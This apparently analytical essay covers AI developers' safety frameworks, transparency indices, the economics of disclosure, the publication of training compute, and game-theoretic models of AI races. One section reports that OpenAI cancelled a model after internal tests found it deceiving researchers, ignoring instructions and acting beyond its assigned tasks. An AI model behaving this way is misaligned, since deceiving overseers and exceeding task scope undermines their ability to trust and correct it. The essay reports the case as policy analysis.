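Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. According to one reviewer, Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had also backed away from its own. The same reviewer considered Anthropic's framework the most detailed in the industry and credited its provisions on third-party audits and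 external review of risk reports. Anthropic therefore weakened its commitments about future conduct but kept or added ways for outsiders to examine its work.

The index deserves some skepticism. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights and leave safety controls to customers. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. These are good reasons not to read much into the difference between a C and a C+. They matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare two versions of a published framework.

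Disclosure revealed this retreat but did not prevent it. WBUR wrote that companies "quietly backed away", which is a little unfair to Anthropic, because its chief scientist explained the change to TIME. The explanation doesn't seem to have hurt the company much, since it still came first in the index.

Disclosure may have helped the retreat spread. OpenAI put its clause about competitors into its 2025 framework, and Anthropic made its own pause commitment conditional the following year. Companies can copy exemptions as well as good practices from a rival's public documents, and can point to those exemptions when criticized. This is speculative, since all four companies were under similar commercial pressure and could have reached the same clause independently. But the race to the top requires companies to imitate each other's published standards, and imitation does not guarantee that the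 standards will rise.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that more than half of them now answer it, after showing little interest at first. Five of the nine did so this time, but xAI did not respond, for the first time since the first edition. Of the eight companies the institute graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta improved, three stayed the same and four got worse. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, could explain some of the decline, but the grades give no sign that being graded has made the companies safer as a group.

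### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (summarised in Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The model looked like a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at tasks done without human help, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon 2026) attributes a similar account to the *New York Times*. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

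OpenAI has now held back a flagship model a few weeks before its planned release because of what testers found. This is good evidence that test results can change what a developer does. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety claims, wrote in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that he did not expect such results to affect safeguards or release decisions much in practice, which was a reasonable view at the time.

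OpenAI's decision not to release the model is much weaker evidence that disclosure changes what a developer does. The public only heard about the decision afterwards, so publicity can't have caused it. The prospect of publicity might have influenced OpenAI, though. If it had released the model, it would have had to describe the deception in a system card or leave it out and risk being caught, a few months after the dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex complied with OpenAI's own framework. It was also about to sign the White House commitments. This kind of pressure is plausible, but it would leave little evidence.

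But OpenAI had other good reasons for the decision. Even businesses that care little about catastrophic risk don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI also knew what such behaviour could lead to. And it gave up fairly little, since it had already launched three GPT-6 models in September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Disclosure let the public see a good decision, but no public evidence shows that it helped cause that decision.

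Accounts from OpenAI's safety staff or board members of how they reached the decision could improve this evidence by showing whether anyone raised the system card, the framework or the law. It would also help to know whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model after the cancellation, since deciding not to sell a model does not by itself stop internal deployment.

### Whether public commitments lead companies to promise less

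The index criticized some companies for weakening safety promises they had made. But DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, so nobody could accuse them of weakening one. Better disclosure could strengthen the incentive to write vague frameworks, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a pledge would bring a company goodwill worth 10 units, and the company sees a 30 percent chance of later wanting to break it. If it were caught breaking the pledge, it would lose 60 units. If outsiders would notice a breach only half the time, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × 60 = 9, and the pledge is just worth making. If better disclosure makes detection certain, the expected loss rises to 18 and the company does better to promise less. A company that is sure it will keep its word loses nothing from disclosure and can still make the pledge. Better disclosure should therefore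 lead companies to make fewer or weaker pledges, but the public can rely more on the ones they make.

Recent frameworks partly fit this pattern. The Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, but that the documents sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. A company that expected a regulator to enforce its framework would have reason to write a longer one that commits it to less.

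Competition explains the same facts as legal exposure, and explains one of them better. A company worried mainly about being caught breaking its promises would make them vaguer in general. Several companies instead made their promises depend on what their rivals do, as one would expect from companies worried about falling behind. Anthropic itself gave this reason. Legal exposure may still have affected the wording, but the evidence that it drove the retreat is circumstantial.

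Companies that made safety commitments and partly retreated from them still scored better in the index's section on safety frameworks than companies without a framework. Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the four companies without frameworks got a D- or an F. Press coverage works against companies that make commitments, since both WBUR and Axios led with the broken ones. A customer or investor who saw only the headlines could think worse of Anthropic than of a company that had never made a commitment.

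The four older disclosure rules didn't have this problem because they didn't rely on promises. Mining companies had to report their citations and restaurants had to post their grades, and neither could improve their records by promising less. The nearest equivalents for AI would be facts that every developer has to report in the same form, such as how long staff used a model before outsiders tested it, or how many serious findings from outside evaluators remain unfixed. A developer could still misreport these figures, as some chemical plants probably did, but it couldn't improve them by rewriting its safety framework.

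## Why competing developers publish some facts and withhold others

Developers still decide most of what they tell the public. AI companies clearly withhold some information, even though the simplest economic theory of disclosure predicts that competition alone would make nearly all of them reveal it. Later versions of the theory explain much of this behavior, including why a company may publish its test scores but not the amount of computation behind them.

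### Why silence should count as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981. Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it, and customers will pay more for a safer product. If every company stays silent, customers can only assume that each has the average score, 50. Every company above 50 would then do better to publish its score.

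Customers can then infer that the silent companies lie between 0 and 50, so they value each at 25. Now the companies between 25 and 50 gain by publishing, which brings the average of the silent ones down to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish.

The argument holds only if readers can verify claims, so that a company can keep quiet but can't lie. They must know that the company has the information, agree about which results are good, and be sceptical enough to treat silence as a bad sign. Disclosure must also be free.

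Robert Verrecchia dropped the last assumption in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), since publishing a fact may help a competitor. Suppose that disclosure costs every company 15 points. A company that publishes ends up with its quality minus 15, and a silent company gets the average quality of all the silent ones. If every company below some threshold *t* stays silent, that average is *t*/2, and a company exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

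*t* − 15 = *t*/2, so *t* = 30

All companies below 30 therefore disclose nothing, and customers value each of them at 15. The threshold is always twice the cost of disclosure, so no company discloses when that cost is 50 or more.

When companies lose something by publishing, customers can no longer assume that a silent company is the worst one. They can't tell whether it is at 29 and protecting valuable secrets or at 2 and hiding something bad. They undervalue the company at 29 by 14 points, but it would lose 15 points by publishing, so it stays silent.

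The threshold also depends on how much customers care about safety. If they reward only half of any difference in safety, the equation becomes 0.5*t* − 15 = 0.25*t*, and the threshold doubles to 60. If they reward 30 percent or less, no company discloses. Since AI customers have little personal stake in preventing misuse, even a modest competitive disadvantage from disclosure may keep most companies quiet about safety.

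*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game. One player learned a number and chose whether to show it to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player did better when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. Lying was impossible and disclosure was free, so the theory predicted that the first player would reveal almost every number.

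The players who held the numbers showed the favourable ones and withheld the unfavourable ones. This was sensible, because they were right on average about how the guessers would respond, and many guessers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld unless they got repeated feedback.

The same mistake would prevent unravelling in the example. If customers go on assuming that silent companies average 50, no company below 50 has a reason to publish, even if publishing is free. Feedback could correct that assumption, but people who read AI companies' disclosures seldom get any. They learn what a company omitted only if there is a leak, a lawsuit or an accident. The guessers in the experiment knew that the other player had seen a number, but outsiders often don't know whether a developer ran a particular test, so they can't tell a company hiding a bad result from one that never ran the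 test.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is probably the best record of what AI companies choose to disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and compute, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 cover its use after release. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough.

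Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, and the average total score rose by about 10 points as a result.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, were in the middle: Anthropic with 46, Google with 41, Amazon with 39, OpenAI with 35 and Meta with 31.

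What companies publish fits the theory fairly well. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results, which also advertise the product. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model, and Wan and colleagues point out that such results could expose a company to lawsuits. Every company published its terms of use, from which a competitor can learn almost nothing. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing information about resources, from which a rival could learn the most.

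The index also includes companies' reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". That may be true in all 27 cases, but a company could give the same reason to hide an embarrassing fact, and readers couldn't tell, just as customers in the example can't distinguish a 29 from a 2.

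Much of what companies publish is also hard to verify. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out that a model was trained on some of the answers.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge some of these pressures, noting that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data and that companies may guard information about compute because they have invested so heavily in it. But on most topics at least one company scores very high and another scores zero, so they conclude that the scores mainly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency. They suggest that the Forum's members want to avoid an especially low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. They know of no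 evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

The explanation for the Forum's members is convincing, but the more general conclusion doesn't follow from the variation in scores, because some companies have much more to lose from disclosure than others. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, and a frontier developer could learn little from how such a small model was made. IBM also sells to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it and so have more reason than an ordinary user to ask how it was made. IBM may value transparency more than its competitors do, but it also has less to lose from disclosure, and its customers are more likely to reward it.

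The index also classifies Amazon as a business-focused company, but Amazon scored 39. Amazon is also a member of the Forum and has more to protect than IBM. One company isn't much evidence, but Amazon's score suggests that having business customers isn't enough to make a company open.

IBM's score may also overstate how much the public learned. Under the 2025 rules, a company that lacks certain information can still get a point by saying so and naming the party that has it. IBM and Writer, which came second with 72, said they lacked information from the businesses that deploy their models, and this probably explains some of their high scores on usage data. The Stanford institute that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, though Wan and colleagues say these did not affect the scoring.

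### How much transparency fell in 2025

The fall from 58 to 41 looks like an industry-wide retreat, but the two editions covered different companies. The published scores allow a comparison of smaller groups:

| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in that year's index | 58 | 41 |
| The nine companies in both editions | about 55 | 49 |
| The seven of these nine that wrote their own reports both times | about 56 | 54 |
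| The five Frontier Model Forum members | 50 | 38 |
| The four companies new in 2025 | not scored | 22 |

Scores for the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points on average, so roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop came from the change in which companies were scored. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney joined the index with low scores, and the five companies that left had scored above average.

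Some of the remaining 6 points came from changes to the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from earlier editions, often making them stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

Who wrote the reports also changed. In 2024 all nine companies wrote their own, but in 2025 the index team had to write the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral. The team's reports scored about half as much as companies' own, partly because companies can include facts they haven't published elsewhere. Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports both times, scores fell by only about 2 points on average, but some changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI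 14.

The headline figure is therefore a poor measure of how much the industry changed, but the Forum's members did become less open. Their average fell by 11 points, and changes to the indicators can't explain all of the drop, because some companies stopped answering questions they had answered the year before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and stopped disclosing which behaviours it restricted in its model.

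Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Bommasani and colleagues, 74 percent of the companies they contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, and 30 percent in 2025. When the index began, Rishi Bommasani hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve (Stanford HAI, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*). This seems to have worked at first, since companies in the 2024 edition each published new information on 16.6 indicators on average.

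This pressure will last only if companies are worse off for refusing. The index team scored six of the companies that didn't submit reports, including Anthropic and xAI, because they were too important to leave out. But Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined and got no score, so a reader who looks only at the rankings would not notice their refusal.

The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index still appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues expected the next one to show more disclosure of training data, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of it. If scores rise on that topic and not on others, that will be good evidence that the law got developers to disclose more about their training data when competition had not.

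### The dispute over training compute

Training compute is among the facts that frontier developers guard most closely. In the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much they used for a model's final training run. The developers whose models are thought to have used the most compute disclosed the least about it. Verrecchia's theory would predict this pattern if disclosure does more competitive harm to developers near the frontier.

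*AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina, Our World in Data, 7 December 2026) argued that companies should have to publish how much compute each model used. AI progress comes partly from more compute and partly from better methods, or "know-how". Compute depends on chip factories, data centres and power supplies, which can take years to build. Know-how has no such bottleneck, so if it accounts for most of the progress, capabilities could keep improving very quickly and governments would have little time to respond. Outsiders can't separate the two without the compute figures.

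They can try to estimate it. If a company reveals which chips it used and for how long, the calculation is simple, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* shows for ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI:

2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 trillion operations per second × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations

The 0.3 is the assumed fraction of the chips' top speed that the training run achieved. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent, so the error from this assumption alone is less than a factor of two. For Llama 4, Meta disclosed the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours, which is enough for a fairly good estimate. The index still treated this disclosure as a partial retreat, because Meta had previously disclosed the number of chips.

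Most frontier developers reveal much less. Epoch AI sorts its compute estimates into three classes, whose 90 percent confidence intervals extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4 is in the widest class because OpenAI left its compute out of the technical report and Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reporting. The top of that range is almost a thousand times the bottom. Ritchie (2026) writes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half the models on Our World in Data's chart have no estimate at all, including almost every leading model of the past year.

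Better estimation won't necessarily fill this gap. When Epoch AI knows little about how a company trained a model, it can estimate the training compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. But to do this it has to assume how efficiently the company used its compute, which is what Bachler and his co-authors want to find out. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study the relationship between compute and benchmark scores.

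Kevin Lacker, a reader who commented on Ritchie's article, objected that companies' compute figures would be inconsistent and that an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new chip. Conventions do differ. Some sources count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI counts it as two. But a twofold error is small compared with a factor of 31, and a company could prevent it by stating its convention.

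Deciding what counts as training is harder. IBM spent $10 million on Granite: $2 million on the final pretraining run, $4 million on processing data, $2 million on searching for good settings, and $2 million on later training and experiments. A company that reported only its final run could leave out most of the work. The index therefore asks for two figures, one for the final run and one that includes experiments.

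Google told the index team that it endorsed the Frontier Model Forum's method for measuring compute but would not publish the result, so the lack of a common method is not what stops it. Its stated reason was that the amount of compute, together with a model's size and other details, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach".

Google's concern makes mathematical sense. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

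compute = 6 × number of parameters × amount of training data

Anyone who knows two of the three main quantities in a training run (compute, model size and amount of training data) can work out the third. If a company used 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters, it must have used about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data, which would be useful for a competitor to know. A company can publish its compute and still keep the other two numbers private, because the same compute could have trained a larger model on less data or a smaller model on more.

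Even the compute figure alone can help rivals. If a developer matched its rivals' best model with a tenth of their compute, the rivals would learn that a much more efficient method existed and was worth looking for. Bachler and his co-authors write that a company serious about transparency has "no good reason" to withhold the number. This goes too far, but they make a good case that the public's interest in the number outweighs the company's.

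Unravelling is also unlikely to lead companies to publish the number, because people disagree about whether a high figure is good. An investor might see heavy use of compute as commitment or waste. Someone worried about rapid progress might be more alarmed by a low figure, since it would suggest that know-how is improving quickly. Readers who can't tell which result would be bad news have no particular reason to think worse of a company for withholding it.

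Some developers have published related figures instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the company's compute allocation as one of three measurements. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log its compute in chip-hours, weighted by type of chip, and publish a breakdown by use. The weighting would address Lacker's point about old and new hardware. In their illustration, capabilities research uses 66 percent of a company's compute normally and 20 percent during a coordinated slowdown. They argue that companies could cheat the basic version, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

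Such a breakdown probably reveals less to rivals than a total for each model does. It could show whether a company was putting more effort into capabilities, but it wouldn't show how much of the resulting progress came from know-how.

OpenAI's perplexity figures, which it published in November, come closer to answering that question. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks perplexity is a better basis than compute for pacing AI development, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. This is a good argument for publishing both. Perplexity shows how much a model has improved, and compute would show how much of that improvement came from using more hardware. But together they would also show competitors how efficient OpenAI's methods are, so publishing compute figures would probably hurt OpenAI more now that it has published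 perplexity.

A developer that voluntarily publishes how much compute it uses gives its rivals useful information and may get none in return. If the law required every developer to publish this figure, each would also learn its rivals' figures.

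## What happens when rivals learn how far ahead or behind they are

If developers knew their rivals' training compute, each would have a better idea of how far ahead or behind it was. This might make the race safer, since a developer with a comfortable lead can spend more time on safety without falling behind. It might also make the race more dangerous, since two developers that learn they are almost level both have a reason to skimp on safety. Researchers have built mathematical models of such races to work out when each effect is stronger.

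### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

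A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 2, the capability gap between teams can be up to twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. When μ is 0.5, a team that drops every precaution can overtake any rival that keeps all of its own.

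The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The probability of disaster then depends on what the teams know about capability. In these formulas, *K* is short for *en* − *e* + 1:

| What each team knows | Probability of disaster when μ is small | Probability of disaster when μ is large |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(*en*), if μ < *en* | 0 |
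| Only its own | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*K*), if μ < *K* | *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Every team's | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if μ < *e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level. Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2 both take full precautions. If one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 55 percent, but it now has a 10 percent risk of disaster if it wins. Its chance of winning safely falls from 50 to 49.4 percent, so the cut isn't worth making.

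When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take most of the risks. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/*K*, or full safety if *x* is at least *K*. The most capable team still wins, so the winner is reckless only if all teams are weak, which is unlikely when μ is large.

When capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams. Suppose *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader takes full precautions, its rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below 0.8, and will do so because it gets nothing if the leader wins. The leader then has to cut its safety to stay ahead, and the two keep cutting until the rival has no precautions left. At that point the leader's safety level is 0.2, so it wins with an 80 percent risk of disaster.

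The rival gives up earlier when there is less enmity. At *e* = 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.4, because the rival could overtake only by lowering its own safety level below 0.2, and it gets just as much from letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). In general, the leader's safety level is the size of its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The formulas give these risks of disaster for four races:

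| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

In the most hostile two-team race, each increase in information raises the risk, and this result made the model well known. But when μ and *e* are both 0.5, public information is safer than private. In that race, a team that knows only its own capability never chooses a safety level above 33 percent, because even the strongest possible team could face a rival nearly as strong. A team that learns from public information that it is 0.25 ahead in capability can raise its safety level to 50 percent.

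Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers had almost no information about their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Frontier developers now know much more. A disclosure rule can't take that knowledge away, so the relevant comparison is between private and public information, which differ less.

The effects of disclosure are also small compared with those of enmity and the number of teams. In the first race, hiding capabilities would reduce the risk from 41.7 to 33.3 percent, but halving enmity would reduce it to 22.9 percent even with everything public. With five teams, going from private to public information adds only half a percentage point to the risk, because some rival is likely to be close behind and a team can guess this without seeing any figures.

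### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped this assumption. They modelled two states racing for a dangerous military technology and kept the trade-off between safety and speed, but gave the state with the lower score some chance of winning:

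leader's probability of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, each side has a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning at *m* = 6 and an 88 percent chance at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the race approaches the one in the 2013 model.

Their main result is that public information is safer than private information unless small leads decide the race. In their simulation with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer when *m* rises above about 6.

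The case of two evenly matched states shows why luck makes such a difference. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by *m*/4 times that amount. Winning, rather than letting an equally careful rival win, is worth *es*, where *e* is enmity and *s* is the safety level. The drawback is extra risk in the half of cases in which the state would have won anyway. The gain and the drawback balance when *esm*/4 equals 1/2, which gives a safety level of 2/(*em*), or full safety if that is more than 1. With enmity of 0.9, the risk of disaster is 89 percent at *m* = 20, 63 percent at *m* = 6 and 26 percent at *m* = 3.

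When each state's strength is public, the danger comes from close races, where states quickly become more careful as luck plays a larger part in who wins. When strength is private, most of the risk comes from weak states that don't know how strong their rival is, and luck changes their choices more slowly. In both cases, luck also adds risk by letting a careless state win more often from behind, but for most values of *m* the extra caution outweighs this added risk.

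Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate and credible information might have prevented the build-up. Such information had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union was further along than he had thought. He then gave speed a higher priority in the American satellite programme.

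These cases can't test the model, because its creators chose them to fit it. The missile case is also more about a false boast than secrecy, but that makes it more relevant to AI, where developers often announce capabilities that outsiders can't check. An exaggerated claim could make rivals hurry to close a gap that doesn't exist.

It is hard to say whether AI is a decisive race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive (high *m*) when the technology is an iteration of an existing one and researchers can predict their progress. Much of frontier AI fits that description, since OpenAI could predict GPT-4's performance from far smaller models. But a company whose model comes out second can still sell it, so losing by a month is much less serious than the race models assume (in their terms, enmity is low).

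This could change if AI systems begin to do most of the work of building their successors. A slightly better model could then produce a much better one, and a small lead might become permanent. Decisiveness and enmity would both be high. Publishing capability information does the most harm under those conditions, but the public would also have the most reason to want it.

In other models, a large gap does not always make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others, which found that a larger gap increases risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' own model, the race also becomes more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can contribute to a disaster. That seems closer to AI, where a developer in second place can also cause an accident.

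### How people behave when they can see their rival

The models assume that competitors calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online to see what people do. Each played a company developing a technology. In every round, the players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

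Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people to play a game in which the player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the more likely the setback was, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of the participants.

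Neither of the study's two main predictions, which were registered in advance, was confirmed. The first was that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but there was practically no difference (a standardised effect of −0.03). The second was that a person's general appetite for risk would predict how often they chose Unsafe, and it did not.

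In unplanned analyses, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous choice. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In another model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the larger effect may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

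The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 percent in one model (*p* = 0.048). A nearly identical model that left out the player's first choice in the game gave a 21 percent reduction, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.113). In the estimates for players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose it again.

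The experiment also didn't test the effect of secrecy, because every player could always see the opponent's progress, last choice and accumulated risk. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI accident could hurt people outside the company. Two players who both chose Unsafe also earned more in each round than two who both chose Safe, which made recklessness unusually attractive. Still, the result about opponents suggests that competitors may react to the safety choices they have just seen each other make. In the two race models, which have no repeated rounds, competitors instead anticipate each other's choices and go straight to the equilibrium.

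### Capability, safety effort and intentions

A rival may learn how capable a developer is, how much effort it puts into safety, or what it intends to do. Both race models vary only what competitors know about capability, and in neither can a competitor see another's precautions before choosing its own. The warning about public information drawn from these models therefore applies to test scores, compute and unreleased AI systems, and is not an argument against requiring developers to publish their safety practices.

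Publishing those practices could still have mixed effects. In the example where *e* = 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, a leader that openly takes full precautions shows its rival how far the rival must cut safety to win. The experiment suggests that careless practices can spread if competitors see them. On the other hand, a developer that wrongly believes its rivals are reckless may feel less pressure to cut its own precautions once it learns how much testing they do.

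A binding minimum safety level would reduce the danger of undercutting. If the law required every team in that example to keep a level of at least 0.5, the leader could stay ahead with any level below 0.7, because the rival could cut its own only to 0.5. The risk of disaster would fall from 80 percent to about 30 percent. This improvement comes from the minimum itself, but the leader will rely on the minimum only if somebody can check that the rival complies.

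A duty to publish safety practices is therefore most likely to calm a race if it covers all the serious competitors and holds them to what they publish. California's SB 53 holds large developers to what they publish, although each still decides how demanding its safety framework will be. The duty also should not require developers to publish capability details that readers don't need. This can be hard because a description of a safeguard may reveal something about the model it protects.

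Intentions affect the race mainly through enmity, which is how much a developer minds a rival winning. That depends on what it expects the rival to do with a powerful AI. If a company explains how it would use such a system and who could overrule its executives, and its rivals believe the explanation, they have less reason to take risks to beat it. In the two-team race with μ = 2, halving enmity did more good than hiding capabilities, so this kind of disclosure could be valuable.

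But statements of intention are easy to make and hard to verify. Developers have already weakened several promises to pause, and their rivals have presumably noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI now make some of their commitments depend on what competitors do, so knowing what competitors are doing matters more. A company that would slow down if the others did needs to know whether they have, and an agreement between rivals would depend on the same information.

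### What OpenAI's loss figures revealed

OpenAI's publication of its perplexity figures on 22 November 2026 is a recent example of a leading developer telling its rivals about its capability. The figures measure pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which is calculated from the probability that a model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithms of those probabilities)

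overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists values, where lower is better, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these values use natural logarithms, the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 means the typical probability of the correct continuation rose from about 40 to 47 percent. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

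METR's estimate that the decline had become about seven times faster comes from fitting two straight lines to these figures. Cotra, Denain and their colleague Cunningham found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Nine months at the later rate brought as much improvement as more than five years at the earlier one. They left out an unreleased internal model that also appeared on OpenAI's chart.

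OpenAI's figures gave the public information that the company's products alone could not. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed them as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining, the first phase of training, was still improving. Mowshowitz noticed that loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concluded that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, and that pretraining was now producing rapid gains too.

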